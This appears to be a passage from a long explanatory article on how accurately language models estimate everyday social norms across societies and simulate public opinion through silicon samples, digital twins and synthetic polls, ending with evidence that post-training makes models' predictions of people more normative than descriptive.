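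If six models have *s* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.8, which are illustrative values, the variance of their average is 0.36 × 0.833 = 0.30. Its typical error is therefore 0.55, hardly better than the 0.6 of a single model, and even infinitely many such models would only reduce it to 0.54. Fifty people with *s* = 1.2 and *r* = 0.05 are each twice as inaccurate as a model, but the variance of their average is 1.44 × 0.069 = 0.099, so its typical error is 0.32. Six such people would do as well as the six models. If people's errors are unrelated to the models' errors, a mixture that gives the models a quarter of the weight and the fifty people the rest has a typical error of 0.27.

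The correlation between models' errors may be lower than 0.8. In the 2025 study, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 across pairs of models. With *r* = 0.5, the six models' average would have a typical error of 0.46, which is a more useful gain but still much less accurate than the fifty people. Chance error in the survey averages accounts for a small part of the measured correlations because it affects every model's score in the same way.

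Models share errors on other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, reports correlations of .74 to .82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical .1 to .3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them, so improving accuracy may not solve the problem. If a user asks three chatbots whether it is rude to read in church and all three agree, the second and third answers add only a little evidence to the first.

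### Ninety societies

Telling how norms differ between societies is harder for models than answering an American user's questions about American manners. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this harder task in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in 10 situations) on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating of every scenario in every society. The researchers explored the GPT-5 results first, then registered two predictions before querying the other three models, and both predictions held in all three.

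Within a single society, the models' estimates followed the survey closely, with an average correlation of .83 to .87 across the 150 scenarios. But a model could achieve a high correlation while knowing very little about that society, because some behaviours are more acceptable than others almost everywhere. A test of knowledge about cultural differences has to compare societies on the same scenario.

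A model can misjudge the size of the differences between societies, their pattern, or both. Suppose a survey measured how acceptable people in three invented societies find eating on a bus, and three models estimated the results.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Spread, relative to survey | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
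| Model 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Model 1 underestimates the differences between the societies, an error known as compression, but a traveller could still use its estimates to find where eating on the bus is most acceptable. Model 2 gets the size of the differences exactly right but ranks the societies wrongly, so a traveller relying on its estimates would avoid eating in society C, where people mind least. Model 3 makes both errors.

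All four real models resembled Model 3, though their correlations were weakly positive. The spread of their estimates across societies averaged 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey, or 47% to 54% after correcting for noise in the survey. The correlation between estimates and survey, averaged over scenarios, ranged from .23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to .33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correcting for noise in both the estimates and the survey raised this range only to .26–.40.

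Within a society, the models' ratings were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey's, so the models did not generally avoid large numbers. The compression remained when Eriksson and colleagues changed the response scale or asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was. They could not establish whether the models lack information about particular societies or have it but do not use it.

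A sensible estimator would understate the differences between societies to some extent. Someone who knows little about Mongolia should guess that its norms are close to the world average. If her guesses correlate with the truth at only .27, as GPT-5's did, she minimises her squared error by giving them about 27% of the true spread. GPT-5's estimates had 49%, so on these averages it exaggerated differences relative to how much it knew about them, even though it still understated the true differences. Stretching its estimates to the correct spread would make them less accurate. The weak correlations are therefore the more serious failure, and correcting them would require better information about each society or better use of it.

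The models also did less well against individuals than they did in the United States. On average across the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to a society's averages than 82% of that society's respondents were. The other three models averaged between 46% and 58%, and figures for single societies ranged from 2% to 99%. As in the first American study, respondents gave their own views.

The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70% of each sample were students. If the samples were wrong about which societies are stricter, a model that ranked them correctly could score lower. However, on three questions about values, the survey's results correlated at .73 to .85 with those of representative surveys. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students also raised its average correlation only from .28 to .30. The samples are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for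 the low correlations. Research on broad values has found something similar to compression. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that telling a model to answer as someone from a given country moves its answers only part of the way towards that country's position.

### Kissing, Arabic and the default country

The models estimated norms much better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's correlation with the survey averaged .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but only .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking, and the other models had a similar ordering. The survey asked respondents what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The more often respondents called a behaviour vulgar, the better the models identified which societies disapproved of it, with partial correlations of .48 to .54 after allowing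 for how much societies differed on each scenario. The models' accuracy had no such relationship with how often respondents called a behaviour inconsiderate. Reporting bias may explain this, but the explanation is tentative because there were only 15 behaviours.

One remedy is to ask about each society in its own language, which Eriksson and colleagues tried for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. This raised the correlations by .04 to .12 and restored between 22% and 69% of the missing spread, depending on the model. Some of the extra spread may have come from the languages themselves, for example if a model uses the rating scale differently in Turkish and in German. In a further test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the extra spread matched the real differences better in only two of the four models.

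Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Each model was scored on how much of the surveyed difference between the two countries its estimates reproduced, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The scores ranged from −.02 to .10 in English and from −.19 to .06 in Arabic. None of the models distinguished the two countries' norms, and prompting in Arabic didn't help.

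Models' errors were smaller in more developed societies. After the researchers removed each society's general level of strictness, the correlation between error and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, ranged from −.52 to −.77. More developed societies also tend to have norms closer to the world average and ratings that vary more from one scenario to the next. Both features make a society's norms easier to estimate, even for a model with no specific information about that society. Accounting for these features removed most of the relationship with development, and in some models all of it, so the relationship is weak evidence that models have learned more about rich countries because those countries produce more text. Development and the variation in ratings are so closely correlated that the analysis can't fully separate their effects. Still,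 the models were no better at estimating how Western societies depart from the world average than how Asian ones do, and if anything they were worse.

The models defaulted to Western norms when the prompt named no society. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to those the same model gave for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, Australia came first and the United States second. However, actual Americans' ratings ranked only between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies. A user who doesn't mention her country will probably get the model's idea of American norms, which differs from what Americans told the survey.

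Norms also change over time, and models seem to estimate these changes poorly. Eriksson and colleagues had the models estimate ratings for about 2003 and for the present, then compared the implied changes with those measured in 26 societies by two surveys some twenty years apart. Much of the models' modest success came from ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones. Without these, only Gemini's estimates correlated clearly with the measured changes (.35), and the other three models' correlations were close to zero.

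### Who would object

*Beyond Right and Wrong* tests whether models can predict who will react to a norm violation, and how. 871 Americans each read three of 450 descriptions of everyday norm violations and said what an observer would do and should do. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, informing an authority and staying away. The observer could be a close friend or relative, a colleague or acquaintance, or a stranger.

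People expected strangers to do nothing 60% of the time, acquaintances 38% and those close to the offender 22%. They expected direct confrontation mainly from people close to the offender (35%, compared with 8% for strangers).

The six models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted too much punishment. They favoured gossip and verbal confrontation, although the three commercial models and one of the open ones shifted towards inaction for strangers. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models moved from gossip to open confrontation, while people still favoured restraint. The models also largely missed the shame and guilt that people expected an offender's friends and relatives to feel on her behalf. A relative who is ashamed may try to make amends for the offender instead of telling her off.

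The benchmark measures what people expect observers to do, and nobody checked those expectations against what observers really do. *Beyond Right and Wrong* acknowledges that people tend to overestimate how strongly others enforce norms, so the models may be even further from real behaviour than from the raters' expectations. Some descriptions also had only three raters. But the result is similar in the comparison across 90 societies, where all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average.

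Several causes are plausible, including training text that contains more outrage than tolerance and post-training that rewards decisive answers. The researchers tested no base models, so they could not tell these causes apart. A user who asks a chatbot how her friends will react if she leaves early may expect more anger than she will meet. In Riyadh, men seem to have held back because they underestimated how many others approved of working wives, and a chatbot that exaggerates disapproval could encourage the same mistake.

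### Advice from a radio panel

One-line scenarios with a rating scale are convenient for researchers, but people usually describe their problems at length and ask what to do. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this by using 3,023 dilemmas from a popular Danish radio programme, on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. In one dilemma, a listener's boyfriend keeps meeting his ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when the listener asks.

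The researchers gave each dilemma to several models without further instructions. They then used language models to break the answers and the panel's discussion into separate actions, each recommended or discouraged, and to match the two lists. Google's Gemma 3 did the matching and was also one of the models tested, which may have favoured it slightly. The overall score is the average of two measures. The first is the number of actions on which both sides gave the same advice, divided by the total number of actions on the two lists. The second counts only the actions both sides mentioned, and measures how often they agreed. Two identical lists would score 0.5 on the first measure and 1 on the second, so a perfect match would score 0.75 overall.

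Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open model, scored highest at 0.568. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 were almost level at about 0.52, and a model from a Danish company scored 0.484. Mistral's advice was shorter and vaguer, which may make it easier to match with someone else's, so its lead may not mean that it understands Danes best. Kostiuk and colleagues report no score for a second human panel, so it is hard to say whether 0.57 is good. The panellists are mostly celebrities speaking on air, and their advice may reflect what is respectable to say in Denmark more than what most Danes think.

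### Whose norms within a country

A national average can hide large differences between groups. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compared 11 models, now well out of date, with 100 American annotators. The models estimated what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb. Every model's answers were closest to those of annotators under 40, and nine models were closest to those aged 18 to 29. The paper also concludes that models favour the affluent, but the evidence is mixed. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and three to people earning less than $30,000. With only 100 annotators, the age and income groups were small. The annotators, like the models, were estimating how many others would agree, so the models matched younger people's beliefs about the consensus, which may differ from younger people's own norms.

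A newer study, *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026), examined regional differences in India by putting 611 questions about everyday customs to five people from each of five regions. An answer was accepted for a region if at least four of the five people agreed. The questions are mostly about descriptive norms, such as what people usually give to new parents, which was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, and the answers were the same for only 52 of these (39.4%). Five people can't represent a region with hundreds of millions of inhabitants, and the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers, so the true level of agreement may be higher. But some differences are plainly real. When asked about games at harvest festivals, southerners named the bull-taming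 sport of jallikattu, and people from central India named kite flying.

Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then answered the same questions with the region named. Only 13% to 21% of their answers were fully correct. Another 61% to 75% were partly correct, typically with the right general idea but with details missing or added. In a separate test, the models chose between the regions' answers to 79 questions about India without being told which region each came from. They picked answers from central and northern India 30% to 40% more often than if they had chosen evenly among the regions, and answers from the east and west less often.

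## How well models reproduce the spread of public opinion

Five people per region are too few to show reliably how much views vary within a country. Opinion surveys cover thousands of people, so they can test more strictly whether a language model reproduces the whole distribution of answers, including the differences between groups and the people who have no view. Most attempts have the model answer the survey many times, each time as a different person, rather than asking it for one estimate.

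### Making and scoring a silicon sample

A silicon sample is a set of survey respondents simulated by a language model. To make one, a researcher chooses the people, either by copying the traits of real survey respondents or by drawing records from a census. She writes each person's traits into a prompt, which might describe a Black man in South Carolina, aged 45 to 64, with a high school diploma, who calls himself an independent and did not vote in 2024. She adds the question and its answer options and asks the model how this person would answer. She then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other traits, and adds them up as a pollster would.

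If *b* stands for a type of person, the estimated share of the population giving answer *v* is

Σ *P*(*b*) × *P*<sub>model</sub>(*v* | *b*),

summed over all types. The census supplies the first factor, the share of each type in the population. This deals with the problem that some kinds of people write far more than others, but only in part, because the second factor still comes from the model. If the model is wrong about how poor independents in South Carolina answer, counting them correctly doesn't help.

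The simplest score compares the overall percentages. Suppose a survey finds 40% approving of the president, 55% disapproving and 5% unsure, and the silicon sample gives 44%, 53% and 3%. The errors are 4, 2 and 2 points, so the mean absolute error is 2.7 points. This score looks better when a question has many options, because the same total error is divided among more of them. A more intuitive measure is the share of synthetic respondents who would have to change their answer to match the survey. This is half the sum of the errors, here 4%.

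When the options form a scale, a model can match the average answer but get the distribution wrong. Suppose half of a country strongly supports a policy (5 on a five-point scale) and half strongly opposes it (1), while every synthetic respondent answers 3. Both averages are 3. Researchers can detect the error by measuring how far, on average, answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match. Here every answer would have to move two steps out of a possible four, so the similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

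A synthetic sample can match the overall distribution of opinion and still be wrong about groups. If it makes Democrats too favourable and Republicans too hostile by the same amount, the errors can cancel out. A full evaluation therefore also compares subgroups, the relationships between answers to different questions and, where the synthetic respondents copy real ones, individuals.

### From short profiles to two-hour interviews

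Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They wrote short first-person profiles of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had OpenAI's GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, complete each one with a vote. The model's choice matched the participant's about 90% of the time, though the profiles included party loyalty, which predicts most American votes.

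Santurkar and colleagues tested a much wider range of subjects in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using about 1,500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and the distance measure described above. The models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' answers on climate change differ from Republicans'. They matched some groups particularly badly, including people over 65 and widowed people, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch. Post-training also narrowed the range of answers. One OpenAI model put more than 99% of its probability on approving of President Biden, though no large group of Americans approves of him so uniformly.

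These models are long out of date, and their prompts contained little information about each person. The strongest case for synthetic respondents comes from giving the model much more. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a model each person's whole transcript and asked it to answer as that person. Such a copy of one individual is often called a digital twin.

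People don't always answer survey questions the same way twice, so Park and colleagues had each participant answer them again two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, the twins matched about 69% of their humans' answers, and the humans matched about 81% of their own earlier ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a relative accuracy of 85%. Twins built only from demographic traits reached 71%, so the interviews added 14 percentage points. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar result, 72% accuracy and 88% relative accuracy, for twins built from people's answers to hundreds of survey questions.

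Twins can achieve high accuracy of this kind without capturing how individuals differ. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and people give the same answer 85% of the time when asked again. If every twin answers yes, the twins are right 80% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 94% (80/85), even though they have captured only the most common answer. A correlation across people reveals this problem because it measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

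*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* used 19 experiments and surveys on new subjects, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share false news, to compare digital twins with the people they were modelled on. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between twins and their humans averaged only about 0.2. Twins given a person's previous answers were only slightly more accurate than a model given no information about that person. In September 2026, Gupta reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins still did not replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

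Errors about individuals can cancel out in a large sample only if they point in different directions, in which case a pollster might not mind them.

### Sixteen questions for 1,000 agents

The most detailed public attempts at synthetic polling come from Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of its own panel of human respondents. Verasight has a commercial interest in showing that synthetic respondents are worse, but it publishes its prompts and its error on each question, and in its fourth study it tried to build the strongest version of the method it could.

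The earlier studies had found large errors. In the first, which Morris (2025) describes in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, average errors ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model. In the second, Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, adding GPT-5, step-by-step reasoning and voting records improved some answers and worsened others, and the results on immigration remained far from the real ones. A third study found an average error of 14.5 points across 52 questions, most of them on nonpolitical subjects such as health care, education and technology.

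For the fourth, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records, which don't include political views. The researchers therefore used statistical models trained on about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to assign each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of the economy and a news source. GPT-5.4 then read each profile and gave a probability for every answer to 16 questions. The table lists some of the errors. The last column is the mean error multiplied by the number of options and divided by two, which gives the share of answers that would have to change to remove the error.

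| Question | Options | Mean absolute error (points) | Answers that would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Approval of President Trump | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Military operations in Iran | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Budget priorities | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Having heard of the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

On the first two questions, the silicon sample was nearly as accurate as a repeat poll of 1,000 people would have been. Party, ideology and past vote almost completely determine the answers to both, and pollsters have published thousands of results on these questions. The strike in Venezuela happened after GPT-5.4's training data ended, which helps explain the largest error. The Iran question also concerned recent events, but its error was smaller. A likely reason is that people's opinions of a president's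 war follow their party much more closely than their memory of the news does.

In the first study, the model produced almost no "don't know" answers to a question about housing. The new prompt helped it a lot by specifying that such answers should make up 18% to 35% of responses on obscure policies and 2% to 5% on presidential approval. These ranges may be reasonable, but they came from the researchers' experience with real surveys, so the model did not estimate unaided how many people had no opinion about statehood for Washington, D.C.

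Adding live news to the prompts made most answers worse. The agents treated the news summary and its estimate of national opinion as instructions, so people who should have disagreed all moved towards the same position. Morris and colleagues got better results by asking a model to research each question and estimate the national result directly, then moving the sample halfway towards that estimate. They added the same constant to every agent's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which shifts the average but keeps the agents' disagreement. For example, if two agents have a 20% and an 80% chance of saying yes and the national estimate is 60%, the target average is 55%, and the agents' chances rise to 25.5% and 84.5%. This version is partly a forecast of the national result, and if the research turns up a published poll, the improvement comes from that poll's respondents.

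Part of the error comes from the census profiles, whose assigned political traits missed their known national distributions by about 3.6 points. Morris and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.0 points of their 6.6-point average error to the language model, but errors from two sources don't usually add directly. If the sources were independent, the squares of their errors would add, and the model's part would be about √(6.6² − 3.6²) = 5.5 points. On either estimate, better profiles alone would not make the method accurate on unfamiliar questions.

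A study of a commercial product was more favourable. According to CMOtech UK, a trade publication, researchers compared a synthetic audience from the company Electric Twin with several human samples recruited to the same targets. The synthetic results fell within the range of the human ones on most questions. However, the human samples differed by as much as 20 points on voting intention, and it is easy to fall within a range that wide. The study is therefore stronger evidence that cheap online panels are unreliable than that synthetic respondents are accurate.

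### Why more synthetic respondents don't help

A synthetic respondent costs very little, so it is tempting to create thousands. Suppose that an infinitely large silicon sample would show a share *p* saying yes, while the true share in the population is *t*. The difference *p* − *t* is the bias. A sample of *n* synthetic respondents gives an estimate that varies around *p* by chance, with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, because each answer is a yes with probability *p*. The chance error averages zero, so it doesn't interact with the bias when the total error is squared. On average,

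error² = bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

With a bias of 6.5 points and *p* = 0.5, a sample of 500 simulated respondents has an error of √(0.065² + 0.25/500), or 6.9 points. Increasing the sample to 5,000 lowers the error to 6.5 points, and larger samples cannot reduce it below the bias. For an unbiased random sample of people, the same increase would reduce the error from 2.2 points to 0.7.

When Morris and colleagues tried this, they found an even smaller gain, with mean absolute error falling from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Their agents gave probabilities instead of single answers, which already removes some of the chance variation.

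The formula can also be used to find the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as a silicon sample. Setting *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* equal to the squared bias gives *n* = 0.25/0.065², or about 59. An unlimited number of synthetic respondents with a 6.5-point bias is therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 59 people. With a bias of 2 points, the equivalent random sample would be 625 people.

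Truly random samples of people are hard to get, though. Verasight estimates that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans respond when a pollster calls or texts, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways that weighting misses. Human polls have a bias term too, and we can tell whether a silicon sample's is larger only by comparing both with an outside standard.

### Fourteen Senate races

Elections provide such a standard, and a forecast made in advance can't draw on results in the model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) tested both kinds of poll on 14 competitive races. For each state, it created 1,000 personas from a population model matched to the 2024 election result and to national figures on party loyalty in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol supplied voting probabilities, and the researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before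 election day.

The forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same date. This measure gives large misses extra weight. The synthetic polls picked 9 of the 14 winners, and the human polls picked 10. An error in the margin is about twice the error in either party's share, so these errors are larger than they would be on the scale used for presidential approval.

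Both methods favoured the Republicans too much, the synthetic polls by 5.7 points on average and the human polls by 3.8. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) likewise found that polls across the country generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Removing each method's average lean from its total error, by subtracting squares, leaves an error of about 6.0 points for the synthetic polls and 5.1 for the human ones. Much of the gap between the methods therefore comes from one national misjudgement, and we can't tell from fourteen races in one year whether it would recur. The synthetic polls did worst with young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are hard to predict from a profile.

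The silicon sample did two points worse than polling averages, which is a decent result for a method that interviews nobody. But it relied on recent surveys for its party figures, and elections are probably the easiest case, since the choice is simple and party predicts it well.

### Which opinions go together

Voters in an election answer one question, whereas researchers often use surveys to find out which opinions people hold together. Suppose half of a country wants higher taxes and half wants less immigration. The same half may want both, each half may want only one, or the two views may be unrelated. A silicon sample could match the survey exactly on each question and still get the relationship between the two views wrong.

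Argyle and colleagues made reproducing the relationships between traits and opinions one of their criteria for a good silicon sample, and found that GPT-3 did this fairly well. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They had ChatGPT answer as participants in the same election survey and rate its feelings towards various social groups. Its average ratings were close to the real ones, but varied much less from person to person. When the researchers used regressions to estimate how each trait related to the ratings, the synthetic data often gave significantly different results from the real data, sometimes with the opposite sign. A political scientist who used the synthetic data to learn why people dislike a group could therefore reach the wrong explanation, even if the average rating was correct.

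The way researchers construct profiles can distort the relationships between people's traits before the profiles reach the model. In Verasight's study of 16 questions, the errors were largest when the sample was split by party: 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Each party's simulated answers were too close to an even split, but those of Black voters and young people, who also lean strongly one way, did not have this problem. The researchers had used separate statistical models to assign party, ideology and past vote from demographic traits. If they drew each trait independently, many profiles would have combinations that are rare in reality, such as Democrats who voted for Trump or conservatives who support the Democrats, and a language model would reasonably give them mixed opinions. This would explain why the errors were largest by party, and the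 fault would lie more in the profiles than in GPT-5.4.

### Changing the prompt or the model

A poll's result should depend on public opinion and the questions asked. Bisbee and colleagues found that the distribution of ChatGPT's answers changed with small changes in the prompt's wording, and that an identical prompt gave significantly different results over three months. Human surveys are also sensitive to how questions are worded. But in a silicon sample, where a model answers in place of people, the results can also depend on the description of the respondent and the layout of the answers. They can also change when the company that runs the model replaces it, even if public opinion has stayed the same.

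*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes three checks that researchers can run before paying for a human survey. The first is to repeat the prompts after a minor model update to see whether the answers stay about the same. The second is to compare the differences between groups with what people who know the subject expect. The third is to check that the average opinion of a population falls between the lowest and highest averages of its groups. For example, if a model estimates support for a policy at 80% among Democrats, 50% among independents and 20% among Republicans, an estimate of 85% for all Americans would contradict those figures. Failing this third check is enough to disqualify a simulated sample, though the figures may still be wrong if it passes.

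Verasight also averaged the results from GPT and Claude, but this left the error essentially unchanged. That would be expected if models from different companies make similar mistakes about opinions, as they do about everyday norms.

### Exaggerated and flattened differences

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026), which built digital twins from profiles of survey respondents and compared their answers with high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. One chapter, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, reports that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

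Pew, like Verasight, has a stake in human polling, and it says that speaking to people is essential to measuring public opinion. But its results fit earlier research. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (May 2026), its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, said studies had found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement.

Verasight's results seem to show the opposite. Its synthetic voters in the Senate races reproduced the direction of most divides between groups, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. Models also understate how much everyday norms differ between societies. Yet the same model could easily make both errors.

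One reason is that the size of a difference depends on what it is compared with. Suppose Democrats rate a policy 6 out of 10 on average and Republicans 4, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each party. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Democrat likes the policy more than a randomly chosen Republican about 71% of the time. Now suppose a silicon sample gives averages of 5.6 and 4.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 within each party. This compresses the gap between the averages from 2 points to 1.2, but the synthetic Democrat likes the policy more about 86% of the time because members of each party are more alike. The model therefore appears to flatten party differences when researchers compare averages, and to stereotype party members when they compare individuals. The reduced variation that Bisbee and colleagues found makes this combination likely.

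Results also depend on how the researcher asks for an answer. If a model always gives the most probable answer for each type of person, a group that is 55% in favour becomes unanimously in favour and one that is 45% in favour becomes unanimously against. The difference grows from 10 points to 100, although the average of two equally large groups stays at 50%. This method also erases differences between groups on the same side, since groups that are 60% and 90% in favour both become unanimous. Asking for probabilities avoids this, but a model that is unsure about a group may give probabilities too close to even, which understates differences between groups. Verasight's studies fit this account. The first used single answers, and the model exaggerated both sides of the housing question. The fourth study and the Senate forecasts used probabilities, and the differences between parties or other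 groups of voters came out too small. The researchers also changed the models and profiles, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Models also have much more training text about some groups than others. American writers often describe what divides Democrats from Republicans, frequently by quoting the most committed members of each party, while very few people write about how Algerians and Saudis differ over eating on a bus. A model may therefore reproduce a caricature if its training text contains one, and otherwise fall back on a general pattern. No study has yet varied the group, the form of the answer and the amount of text separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

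When someone asks a chatbot what Republicans think of a policy, leaving out the variation within the group is probably the more misleading error. If 60% of Republicans oppose the policy and the chatbot answers that Republicans oppose it, the answer is right about the majority but omits the other 40%.

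## Reporting what people approve of and giving a verdict

Someone who asks a chatbot what Republicans think of a policy wants a report, but someone who asks "Is it all right to read my partner's messages?" may want either a report of what other people think or a verdict. A chatbot can easily mix the two, because the second question has at least four answers.

### Four answers about a partner's phone

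One answer describes what people do. Pew Research Center's *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (2020) reports that 34% of American adults with a partner said they had looked through their partner's phone without the partner knowing. A YouGov poll put the figure at 19%, but it covered Americans in general and used a different question. Both polls rely on people admitting to it, so the true shares may be higher.

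A chatbot could instead report what people say they approve of. In its published questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2020) asked 4,860 adults whether secretly looking through a partner's phone is "ever acceptable", regardless of whether they would do it themselves. Of these, 42% said never, 28% rarely, 21% sometimes and 8% always. A chatbot could accurately report either that 70% of Americans find it rarely or never acceptable or that 57% find it acceptable at least on rare occasions, though the two statements leave opposite impressions.

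What people privately approve of may also differ from what they tell pollsters. Of the Americans who admitted to YouGov that they had gone through a partner's phone, 73% said they didn't regret it. Some of them may approve of snooping in general, and others may think it wrong except in a case like their own. To find out whether people hide their approval, researchers could ask them how many statements on a list they agree with, rather than which ones, as Bursztyn and colleagues did in Saudi Arabia.

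The fourth answer is the model's own verdict on whether reading the messages is right. No survey can confirm or refute that.

Suppose a chatbot replies, "Lots of people do it, but most people see it as a breach of trust, so it's not okay." The reply goes from behaviour to stated opinion to a verdict, and the word "so" implies that the verdict follows from the opinion. It does only if majority opinion is always right. The reverse can also happen, when a model trained to give a negative verdict on something writes that "most people" disapprove of it. In either case, the user can't tell whether the reply is reporting other people's disapproval or giving the model's own verdict.

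### Predicting people before and after post-training

Post-training could build this confusion into a model by moving its predictions of what people do towards what people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* tests this with 120 pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

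- **Bargaining.** Two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value each round.
- **Persuasion.** Over 20 rounds, a seller who profited from every sale recommended products of varying quality to a buyer.
- **Negotiation.** A buyer and a seller alternated price offers, and either could leave to trade with someone else.
- **Repeated matrix games.** Players spent ten rounds either choosing whether to cooperate or defect, or trying to coordinate on one of two options when each preferred a different one.

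For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible move. They scored the model by the correlation between these probabilities and what people did. After they excluded pairs in which neither model predicted well, the base model scored higher than the post-trained model in 213 of 235 comparisons. It still did better by about five to one when both models received prompts in the same format. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained ones either. With that prompt, base models scored higher in 105 of 108 comparisons. Asking a model for a descriptive answer may therefore not be enough to get one.

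The result reversed when players had no shared history. In the first round, post-trained models won more comparisons in bargaining (61 to 32), persuasion (30 to 23) and negotiation (39 to 33). From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 31 to 8 and 56 to 1 in the same three games. Post-trained models also did better on matrix games played only once (57 of 71 pairs) and on choices between lotteries (62 of 90), so post-training had evidently not just made models worse at predicting how people behave.

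The paper's explanation is that human raters reward answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, whereas people in long games bluff and retaliate. The standard mathematics of post-training shows how this could distort predictions. Let *π*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) be the base model's probability of response *x*, and *r*(*x*) the reward for it. Training looks for new probabilities *π*(*x*) that maximise

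Σ *π*(*x*) [*r*(*x*) − *β* ln(*π*(*x*)/*π*<sub>0</sub>(*x*))],

where *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one, gives

*π*(*x*) ∝ *π*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) *e*<sup>*r*(*x*)/*β*</sup>.

Suppose a base model gives a 34% chance that a woman in a story reads her partner's messages, and raters prefer the version in which she doesn't by 1.5*β*. Training multiplies the odds of the approved version by *e*<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 4.5, so the predicted chance that she reads them falls to 10%, even though people's behaviour hasn't changed.

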